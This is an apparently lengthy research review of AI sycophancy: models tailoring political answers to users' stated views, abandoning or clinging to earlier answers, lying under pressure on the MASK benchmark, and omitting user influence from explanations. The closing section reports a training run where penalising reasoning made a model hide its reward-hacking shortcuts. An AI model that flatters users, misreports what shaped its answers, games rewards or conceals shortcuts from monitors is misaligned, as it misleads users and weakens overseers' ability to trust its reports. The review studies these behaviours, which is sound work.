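On climate change, the judges gave a 10 to answers that called it both mainly human-caused and a serious threat. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all averaged at least 9.8 with strong sceptics. Gemma's answers also stayed close to the scientific consensus, but only 52 to 58 per cent of its answers to sceptics took a position, compared with at least 96 per cent for other users. Grok averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down the danger, and about a quarter sided with the sceptic outright. Grok moved back toward the consensus when pressed for a straight answer, so it accommodated sceptics most in its first reply.

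An additional test on vaccine safety, judged only by GPT-5.5, produced larger departures. Grok averaged 5.21 with strong sceptics and 3.71 with moderate ones, and Gemma averaged about 8 with both. An assistant can therefore give different people different answers even on a question where scientists agree.

All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history judged the Nazis too harshly. After Timoneda corrected the scores, four of them scored 10 with this user every time. Most systems had answered the final question, "was it evil or not?", with only "Yes", and the automated judges, which saw the answer without the question, often gave it a 0 or a 5. Timoneda was clearly right to read those answers in context, and the errors show that automated scoring can fail badly on short replies.

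### Guns, and a newer Grok

After the abortion questions, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, a topic nobody had mentioned. The user's view on abortion was therefore an identity cue, and only Grok's answers shifted to match it. Among Grok's answers that took a position, 35 per cent were a plain "Yes" when the user was strongly anti-abortion, and none were when the user supported abortion rights.

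That 35 per cent is 16 answers out of 46. The statistical result also disappears when Claude Opus 4.8 is the only judge, because it scored both "Yes" and "No" as 5. The count of plain answers avoids this problem and is better evidence. However, the test made spillover more likely than usual, because the user had just asked Grok to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal.

Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 scored both sets.

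| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 adapted its answers to both sides. Grok 4.3 no longer adapted to strong liberals and took a position with conservatives much more often. Timoneda describes the newer version as significantly more conservative. That description fits the answers strong liberals received and the pattern of who received an answer, but moderate conservatives received less conservative answers than before. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so a test reporting only the average would have found little change.

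The direction of the change fits the stated aims of xAI, Grok's developer, whose leaders have promoted it as an alternative to assistants they considered too progressive. The figures don't show whether xAI intended the change. Some also rest on very few answers, since Grok 3 took a position only twice when talking with strong conservatives.

### Identity labels and stated opinions

Timoneda's users stated opinions, while the questionnaire experiment used party labels. Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of cue in the same 13 models, using news items based on 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. The model commented on each item in one of four conditions: no information about the user, a description of the user's political type, an emotional first-person opinion from someone of unknown politics, or both the description and the opinion. Three AI judges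 scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

Labels and opinions each moved most models toward the user, but the models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76 across 13 models). Fu and colleagues measured each signal's effect as the gap between a model's answers when the signal pointed right and when it pointed left. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 points with labels and 10.3 with opinions. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15.8 with labels and −5.2 with opinions, which means that Kimi's answers tended to move away from the opinion the user had just given. A test that used only opinions would miss how far labels move Kimi toward the user.

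When the prompt contained both signals, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model. The two separate shifts would have added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two. A likely reason is that the signals overlap. A model can use a label to guess what the user thinks, but the guess adds little once the user has stated a view. A model that has already moved a long way also has less room left on the scale.

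Part of the shortfall arises because the researchers averaged the size of each shift and ignored its direction, and many prompts paired a label with the opposite opinion. If a label moves an answer 4 points right and an opinion moves it 3 points left, the two together should move it by 1 point, even though their sizes add up to 7. However, Fu and colleagues also found a shortfall when the label and the opinion agreed, which is better evidence that the signals overlap.

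When a user's political label conflicted with the opinion they expressed, the models sometimes shifted toward the label. For example, when a user described as a committed conservative gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right. Their answers suited a typical conservative better than the user who was asking. The judges agreed with each other less in this condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

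Labels also left fewer visible signs of bias than opinions did. The judges found that 9 per cent of comments omitted one side's facts when the model knew nothing about the user, compared with 20 per cent when it had a label and 28 per cent when it had an opinion. Someone who has mentioned only their politics may therefore get a slanted answer that looks fairly balanced.

### Loaded words and real histories

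Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten topics, using loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants", and loaded premises, which build one side's assumption into the question. For example, a question about immigration might begin by mentioning pressure on public services or economic growth. On a five-point scale, answers to the two sides' wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for premises.

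The effect of premises is larger than that of terms and harder to interpret. Replacing one term with another can leave the question the same, but a premise adds a claim that a good answer may have to address. In the multiple-choice version, the two sides' statements were separate propositions, so a model could consistently agree with both. The results for terms are better evidence of accommodation, though a loaded term can also imply a claim.

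Even commercial models varied widely in how much wording changed their answers. In multiple-choice answers, changing a term made GPT-6 Luna switch sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in less than 1 per cent. Haiku's answers still varied with the politics people stated, differing by 0.61 points between liberals and conservatives, the smallest gap among the models in that comparison. The largest gap was 1.48 points, for Qwen 3.6.

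All these experiments used invented users who made their politics easy to detect, whereas real conversations are mostly about other things. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. They sent an average of 90 messages, many of them about coursework, writing and everyday problems. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, once with a student's history and once without it. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own political views.

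Having the history made no reliable difference on average. Ratings rose by 0.18 for Claude and fell by 0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini, both well within chance. But each model also guessed the student's politics from the history, and the student judged the guess's accuracy on a five-point scale. For each extra point of accuracy, the explanations written with the history were rated 0.20 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini.

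This fits the idea that a model needs information about its audience before it can adapt to it, but the evidence is modest. The students rated both the guess and the explanations, and the analysis didn't adjust for how generously each student rated, so students who tended to give high ratings could account for some of the link between the two. Students whose politics were easy to guess may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

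A model can become more agreeable about personal matters in a long conversation without having learned anything about the user, whereas tailoring a political answer requires some idea of the user's politics. Jain and colleagues gave five models ten stories in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model's advice contained no hint of criticism. Adding a short profile of a student user, with an instruction to personalise, raised this share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, but didn't reliably change it for GPT-5.1. For Llama 4 Scout, even unrelated conversations with no personal details raised it by 15 points.

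### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which endorses intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. There, OpenAI also says its models should be objective by default and should not steer users with an agenda. The version in force during Timoneda's experiment has sections headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to intentionally use its own instructions to ChatGPT to compromise objectivity.

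Anthropic says it aims to be even-handed and trains Claude to give different viewpoints equal depth and rigour. In November 2025 it published a test in which models argue opposite sides of an issue in response to paired prompts. It reports scores and refusal rates for its own and competing models. OpenAI has a similar test, with about 500 prompts written with five different political slants.

Both tests vary what the user asks but leave out who the user is. Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's statement on even-handedness explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

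Timoneda concludes that both companies' models treat the two sides unequally, and GPT-5.5 much more so. GPT-5.5's willingness to answer fits the rule that no topic is off limits, but it is hard to call an answer objective if another user would have received a different one. Claude's results on abortion raise the question of whether a model is even-handed if it withholds its view from one side more often than from the other. The test by Claude's developer doesn't address this question.

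### When adapting to the user helps

Jain and colleagues argue that a model can personalise an answer without mirroring the user. In a political discussion, it can acknowledge what the person believes and still introduce other perspectives. They think some mirroring may be welcome in personal advice and inappropriate in politics, so they recommend that developers decide how much to allow for each task.

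Whether an assistant should adapt a political answer to the user depends on the kind of question as well as the subject. Timoneda's users said they were deciding how to vote. If one of them had asked which candidate shared their view of abortion, the right answer would have depended on that view. An assistant can also reasonably begin with the concern a person has raised, or explain an opposing argument in terms they will recognise, without changing the content of its answer.

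Timoneda's users asked whether abortion should be legal and said that a straight answer would help them form an opinion. Someone who asks that wants a judgement independent of their own. If the assistant bases its verdict on what they have just said, it repeats their opinion as if it were a second one, and they may become more confident without having learned anything. If the assistant has a settled view, at least one of two opposite verdicts also misstates it.

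One practical test of answers tailored to different users is whether each user could read the other's answer without feeling misled. A liberal and a conservative could compare explanations of abortion law that use different examples and find nothing wrong. They would object if the assistant had told one that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and the other that it should be banned. The test also catches omissions, because an answer can mislead by leaving out evidence the user would dislike, even if every sentence is accurate.

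An assistant passes this test if it declines to share a view with any user, but not if it declines with only some, because those users would learn that others had received one. Declining with everyone is less helpful to people who want a judgement, and on vaccines or climate change it would withhold a well-supported answer.

Users can't make the comparison themselves, since they see only their own conversation. Jain and colleagues suggest that assistants show which remembered details shaped an answer and let users reduce personalisation. They also suggest that a system could compare its answer with the one it would have given without the user's history, and offer other perspectives if the two diverge.

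## How models treat an answer they have already given

People who have stated a view and expect to justify it tend to give one-sided reasons for it. A language model is in a similar position when a user objects to its answer. It sometimes keeps the answer and sometimes abandons it at the first objection.

A model is engaging in defensive bolstering only if having already answered makes the reasons it gives more one-sided than they would otherwise have been. It can also keep its answer without bolstering. It reads the whole conversation before each reply, so it may repeat an answer just because the answer is there. Its training may also strongly support the answer, in which case it would probably give the same answer even if it couldn't see its earlier one.

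### Showing and hiding the first answer

Researchers can delete a model's earlier answer from the conversation it reads, whereas they can't make a person forget one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this to measure how a model's first answer affects its second. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes belonged to a particular city.

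After the model answered, a second prompt described an adviser, supposedly another language model that was right between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the prompts, and the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half. The model then gave a final answer, which the researchers counted as a change of mind if it differed from the first.

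They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. They then compared its final confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would recommend. When the adviser disagrees, the rule is:

new confidence = c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

Here c is the model's initial confidence and a is the adviser's accuracy. If a model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. In the table, a positive confidence error means that the model was more confident than it should have been under the rule.

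| Adviser | Changed answer: first answer hidden | Changed answer: first answer shown | Confidence error: hidden | Confidence error: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreed | almost 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagreed | 85% | 39% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Based on the reported averages, the model contradicts itself roughly 12 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice. Seeing its first answer removed this variation. It also made the model more confident, although the model had learned nothing new, and the model gave way to an adviser who disagreed less than half as often.

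The model also overreacted to disagreement. When its answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it by about the right amount. An overreaction of that size would take the model in the example from 80 to 37 per cent, and it would switch answers. When the model could see its answer, it still overreacted by a factor of 2.0, but the added confidence from seeing the answer more than made up for this. Its confidence in that condition was nearly correct because the two errors largely cancelled out.

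Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may have made models defer too much to other people's opinions. But "criticism" is a loose description of the condition in which the model's first answer is hidden, because nothing in the model's input then shows that the adviser is contradicting that answer.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their answers more often when they could see them. Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for this on Gemma. When they replaced its correct answers to very easy questions with the wrong ones, Gemma changed the answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when it saw its own correct answer, so it was not just copying the answer it saw. The effect also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it doesn't depend on the prompt outweighing what the model learned in training.

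The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models, like people, have a drive to be consistent with themselves. This describes the behaviour well, but it is odd that another model's answer had no effect when an adviser's answer had a large one. Some of the difference may come from how the prompts presented the two answers. The model also replied with a single letter, so the experiment can't show whether it would have argued one-sidedly.

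### Calling an answer the model's own

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) later tested whether ownership matters by attributing the same moral view to the model itself, the user or another AI. Models stuck to the view far more often when the prompt called it their own past judgement than when it attributed the view to another AI, and the result for the user fell in between. The word "your" accounted for the effect. Models even defended views they had not preferred when first asked. The effect was large in older models but much weaker in newer ones.

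However, telling a model that it wrote a text can also make it abandon its answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models received an argument against an answer they had given. Telling them that they had written this argument in an earlier session made every model more likely to switch, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Models seem to give more weight to any text labelled as their own, which looks more like trusting a source than defending a position.

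Seeing their own earlier answer also affects some models much more than others. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied AI agents that faced a majority who disagreed with them. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 per cent when that answer was hidden. A Llama model gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's answer can influence its answers to later questions, even when nobody has asked it to be consistent. Removing a single pattern of internal activity from each of the 22 models tested eliminated this influence. This suggests that models can stay consistent with an earlier answer without reassessing the reasons for it.

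### How settled the answer is

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how much a model's resistance to objections depends on how settled its answer is. They tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 240 short moral stories. After a model called an action wrong or acceptable, the user added one line and the model answered again. The researchers compared the result with the same conversation without the user's line.

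Researchers measured how settled each answer was by asking each model the same question 21 times. When the user fairly confidently stated the opposite opinion, models were about 40 percentage points more likely to switch if at least four of the 21 answers had differed from the rest than if all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the user's statement raised the switching rate by 91.7 percentage points on its least settled questions, and by 17.5 points even on those it had answered the same way every time.

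Huang and Zhang also replaced a model's usual answer with the one it gave less often. Most models then tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. An evaluation that counts every switch as sycophancy would therefore misclassify these cases.

Which models change their answers depends on the kind of objection. How a model responds when a user states the opposite opinion hardly predicts how it responds when the user just questions the answer (an average rank correlation of −0.01). GPT-5 mini switched 38.1 percentage points more often after the user's opinion but only 4.7 points more often after a tentative challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Claude Opus 5 did not shift in either case. When challenged on arithmetic questions, one model reworked the problem and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without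 showing any working.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Psychologists have long studied whether people who argue for a position come to agree with it, especially if they feel they chose to argue for it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) adapted this research to GPT-4o. The model wrote a favourable or unfavourable essay about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

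The larger of two studies had 900 trials. Half of the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay, and the other half said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to the researchers. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
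| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Unfavourable to Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the position of its essay whether or not the prompt offered a choice, but they shifted more when it did. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay could have influenced the ratings just by being in the conversation. They argue that this wouldn't explain the effect of choice, which they interpret as a functional counterpart of a human sense of self. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain that effect either.

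In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times, with the user supplying the essay in some conditions. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay whoever had written it, which is good evidence that the ratings can shift even when the model hasn't argued for the position. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the study that varied choice. They argue that language models often respond to small changes in wording, which could explain that study's result without the model having anything like a self.

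In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human and present new data that they say invalidate the criticism. The effect of choice therefore remains disputed. One simple explanation for it is that someone who volunteers to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone who follows an order. A model that has learned to produce plausible continuations of text could therefore rate him higher after a voluntary essay, without any drive to be consistent.

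The human result is also less secure than Lehr and colleagues suggest. The largest multi-laboratory test of the same procedure, which Sleegers and colleagues discuss, failed to replicate it, possibly because the test did not successfully manipulate participants' sense of choice. Either way, GPT-4o's essays are not evidence of bolstering, because the researchers asked for one-sided essays and GPT-4o wrote them before giving its ratings.

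### Political positions under argument

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, with arguments for or against them either alongside the question or after the model had answered. Arguments against a statement moved all four models further when they came after the answer, the opposite of what would be expected if models defended their answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, Llama 3.2 moved an average of 1.44 points when the argument came after its answer and 0.48 when it came with the question. The timing of arguments in favour made no consistent difference.

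These figures call for some caution because the paper lists identical average positions for DeepSeek-R1 in the two settings but different average shifts. How firmly the models held their answers also depended on the subject. Their answers about racial superiority were among the most rigid, while those about whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation changed easily.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested longer arguments in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Claude Opus 4.6 played users who talked with 13 assistants in Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, vaccines and Brazilian economic policy. On each topic, one user supported a claim, one opposed it and one was undecided. After five turns, an AI judge decided which side the assistant's last reply favoured. An assistant counted as mirroring its users if it sided with both the supporter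 and the opponent.

The median assistant mirrored users on 50 per cent of topics when they asked for its opinion, and on 79 per cent when they argued without asking for one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21 to 87 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose only from 5 to 8 and Kimi K2's fell from 32 to 24. These figures are not from the 21-model study that La Banca reports, in which nobody argued with the models.

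Each user argued for only one side, so an assistant that gave weight to good arguments could appear to be mirroring the user. But the assistants presumably already knew the main arguments on both sides, so hearing one side again should not have changed their conclusions so often.

Nogueira and colleagues also tested whether a user could argue an assistant out of a position it had already taken. They took 200 cases in which an assistant had favoured one side when talking to an undecided user, then had a model play another user who argued for the other side. Opus 4.6 won the assistant over in 71 per cent of cases, and two weaker models did so in about 59 per cent. The gap was smaller where the assistant had started out neutral, with the strongest arguer succeeding in 84 per cent of cases and the weakest in 77 per cent. As assistants, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 changed sides in only 6 to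 27 per cent of cases across all three arguers.

However, the assistant had taken its original position in a separate conversation, so it had no earlier answer to see or defend. These results measure how well supported a position is, and provide little evidence about commitment to a previous answer.

The researchers also judged every turn of 289 conversations, which is more relevant to commitment. The assistant's position stayed the same throughout in only 31.5 per cent of them. Among conversations with a partisan user, 44 per cent began with a reply that didn't match the user's side and ended with one that did. But the most common change was from neutrality to one side, which is different from abandoning a stand. Individual results are also noisy, since repeating the same setup produced the same verdict only 79 per cent of the time.

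### Looking for one-sided reasons

Huang and Zhang tested whether having written reasons for an answer makes a model less likely to change it, as it might if models defended their answers as people do. They replaced a model's first answer with either a bare verdict or a verdict and reasons that the same model had written. The reasons reduced the effect of the user's opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Filler text of the same length, which claimed that the model had thought carefully but gave no argument, produced much of the same reduction.

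Reasons had a clearer effect when the user did not object. When a model saw only the verdict of an answer it usually would not give, it switched about half as often as it would have if answering afresh. Adding the reasons lowered this to 37 to 40 per cent as often. Written reasons therefore help to keep an answer stable, but do little to stop a model switching when the user disagrees. These results still don't test bolstering, the effect of an answer on the reasons that follow it.

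van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, came closer to the two orders in Tetlock's 1989 experiment. They gave four models personal dilemmas from an online forum and varied whether the verdict or the explanation came first, as well as where the instructions appeared. Verdicts matched across the structured versions of the instructions only 67.6 per cent of the time. Models disagreed with themselves on 4 to 13 per cent of dilemmas when the prompt did not change, so chance is unlikely to explain all of this. But the researchers scored how confident the explanations sounded, which doesn't show whether they left out the other side.

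Reasoning models can settle on an answer before they state it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted agents at many points in their reasoning and made them choose an action. Their preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the preference almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The remaining reasoning could involve bolstering or careful checking, and the timing alone can't distinguish them.

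*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that when models sided with a user on questions that have no correct answer, the main distortion in their reasoning was one-sidedness. This is the best evidence that models produce one-sided reasons, but those reasons supported the user's position rather than one the model had already taken. The models behaved more like a person preparing to agree with a known audience than a person defending an earlier position.

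A direct test would follow the 1989 design. Some copies of a model would answer a political question and then list their thoughts, while others would list their thoughts first. Half of each group would also learn that the user would ask them to justify the answer. In further runs, the researchers would hide the answer or replace it with the opposite one. The possible explanations predict different results:

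| Explanation | Answer hidden | Opposite answer planted as the model's own | Thoughts listed after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the conversation | Answer varies more | Model keeps the planted answer | No more one-sided than before |
| The answer is well supported | Answer stays the same | Model returns to its usual answer | No more one-sided than before |
| Defensive bolstering | Thoughts become more balanced | Model builds a case for the planted answer | More one-sided, especially if it expects to justify the answer |

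The prompt would have to ask for considerations on both sides. Otherwise, a model that has just answered might treat a request for its thoughts as a request to explain its answer, and give one-sided reasons because it was following instructions.

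## Whether a model's shifted answer reflects what it represents as true

People are insincere when they state a view they don't hold. To apply this idea to a language model, researchers need something to compare its answer with. They have used the model's answers in other contexts, the information encoded in its internal activity, and its written reasoning.

These comparisons can give different results. Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a model agrees. If the model answers Canberra whenever nobody mentions Sydney, its answers are inconsistent, but the user's remark may have changed what it represents as true. If its internal activity still represents the claim as false while it agrees, the case looks more like lying. If it justifies the answer by citing Sydney's size when the user's remark caused the answer, it misreports the cause. A model can do any of these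 things without being conscious or intending to deceive anyone.

### Answers with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models give consistent answers in different contexts. One prompt pressures a model to state something false, though the model can evade the question. Other prompts then elicit its answer about the same claim three times without the pressure. If those three answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief and counts a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. If they are inconsistent or show no knowledge, it records that the model has no belief. The benchmark also scores accuracy separately, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every context counts as honest but inaccurate.

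*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples into six types. Some give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others ask it to invent statistics or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Still others test whether it sticks to a falsehood it has already stated. Even leading models readily lied in these situations.

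Most of these prompts give the model a task that calls for a falsehood. A user who mentions voting Republican isn't asking for a falsehood, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about political tailoring. It also counts the model's answer without pressure as the genuine one. That is reasonable for well-known facts but less so for political questions, where the default answer may itself suit an audience the model has inferred.

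### Following an answer through a model's layers

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, and the model calculates its next token from the last layer's numbers. Researchers can read these numbers at any layer, so they can look for the layer where a user's opinion changes the answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, did this with multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters each question twice, once alone and once with a remark from the user such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, but the models chose it 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1. Some, such as OPT and Pythia, are older models not trained as assistants. They probably contained little knowledge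 of the answers for the user's opinion to override.

The researchers then examined two of the better models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took the numbers at each layer and applied the calculation that the model normally applies only after the last one. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a raw score for each answer, as if the model had stopped at that layer. They converted the raw scores to a common scale:

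decision score = (answer's raw score − lowest raw score) / (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

If the raw scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 3, the decision scores are 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.5. The answer with the highest raw score always gets 1, however small its lead, so the measure shows which answer a layer favours but not how strongly.

In the first ten of Llama's 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear advantage. Results for the two versions of the prompt began to diverge around layer 16. Llama increasingly favoured the correct answer when the prompt contained only the question, but adding the user's opinion made it increasingly favour the user's answer, which was dominant by about layer 19. A broader measure of the difference between the two versions rose sharply only in later layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the preference shifts first and the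 model's representations change more deeply afterwards.

When the user had given an opinion, Llama's layer scores never strongly favored the correct answer. This looks more like a person being swayed while thinking than one hiding a conclusion, whereas the paper's title suggests that Llama works out the truth and then overrides it.

The researchers tested for cause and effect by swapping Llama's activity at layer 32 between the two versions. Inserting activity from the question alone reduced agreement with the user by 36 per cent, and the opposite swap raised agreement to 47 per cent. However, layer 32 is the last layer, so replacing its activity comes close to replacing the answer. A swap around layers 16 to 19, where the answers began to diverge, would be a better test of what caused the change.

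Two other results suggest that the models were not just treating the user's opinion as evidence. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed each model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points, although an expert's opinion should count for more. By contrast, people expecting to hear a message shifted much further toward an expert than toward a peer. The models also agreed 13.6 per cent more on average when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the same belief to someone else, a difference that the quality of the evidence does not explain. These models are small, and larger ones may respond more to expertise.

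### Whether the error still registers

The logit lens shows which answer is most probable at a given layer. The user's answer could be the most probable even if the model also carries information that this answer is false. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for that information in twelve open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. One measurement tracked how much each head's output changed depending on whether a user's belief about a trivia question was right or wrong. A second, with different content, compared each head's output on true and false statements that no user had endorsed. In the median model, 67 per cent of the heads whose output changed most in one measurement were also among those that changed most in the other. So models seem to process a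 user's mistake partly in the same way as any other false statement.

Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist mistaken users, while its ability to recognise false statements doesn't depend on them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same, but at 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing true or false. Silencing the heads was less informative in the largest models, and Pandey attributes this to other components performing the same function.

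Training can change how often a model agrees without removing this signal. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B agreed with mistaken users 39 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3, which applies newer training to the same pretrained weights, did so 3.5 per cent of the time. The number of shared heads among the 72 most responsive fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B not to agree with mistaken users, which reduced its agreement from 28 to 2 per cent and left the relationship between the two signals almost unchanged.

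Pandey concludes that models register the error and agree anyway. The evidence that they register errors is good, but the evidence that they do so when they agree is weaker. The main measurements average over all prompts where the user was wrong, whether or not the model agreed, and Gemma-2-2B resisted on 72 per cent of them. The error signal could be weakest on the questions where the model agreed. That would fit the silencing result, since a weaker signal led to more agreement. A stricter test would measure the signal only when the model agrees with a mistake that it can correct in other contexts.

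### What models leave out of their explanations

Reading a model's written reasoning or explanation often doesn't show whether a user's remark changed the model's answer, though it would be the simplest way to find out.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models report the influence of a user's suggestion. They asked each factual question once with the suggestion and then four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present but at most once in the four attempts without it. A model that gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion would probably have given it anyway. They told the models to end each answer by naming any information they had relied on.

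Nine of eleven leading models credited influential suggestions only 1 to 31 per cent of the time. The other two credited them more often but also credited suggestions that had made no difference. The researchers combined both kinds of mistake in one score:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited) / 2

GPT-5.5 credited 55 per cent of influential suggestions and left 77 per cent of the others uncredited, so it scored the average of the two, 0.66. No other model scored higher. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of influential suggestions but also 65 per cent of the others, so it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

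A model that doesn't mention the user's influence on its answer isn't necessarily concealing it. An accurate report depends on what the model would have answered without the user's suggestion, but the model has only the prompt that includes the suggestion. People also have to infer the causes of their own behaviour, and the psychologists who studied early agreement suspected that people often do it without being aware of it.

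Models can learn to report more accurately whether a suggestion influenced them. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers, each paired with a corrected statement of whether the suggestion had mattered. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, though it still made a mistake in about one response in six. Even when its answer matched the suggestion, it could distinguish suggestions that had influenced it from those that hadn't, so it wasn't just crediting every suggestion it agreed with. This suggests that a model's activity contains useful information about what influenced it, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to report.

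A model trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer. A user who reads only the answer would miss an acknowledgement made in the reasoning. All of these tests involved an explicit suggestion on a factual question. Reporting the influence of a political remark made several messages earlier would probably be harder for a model.

### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

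Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the model's use of language associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent. Yet signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the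 unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from only two runs. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

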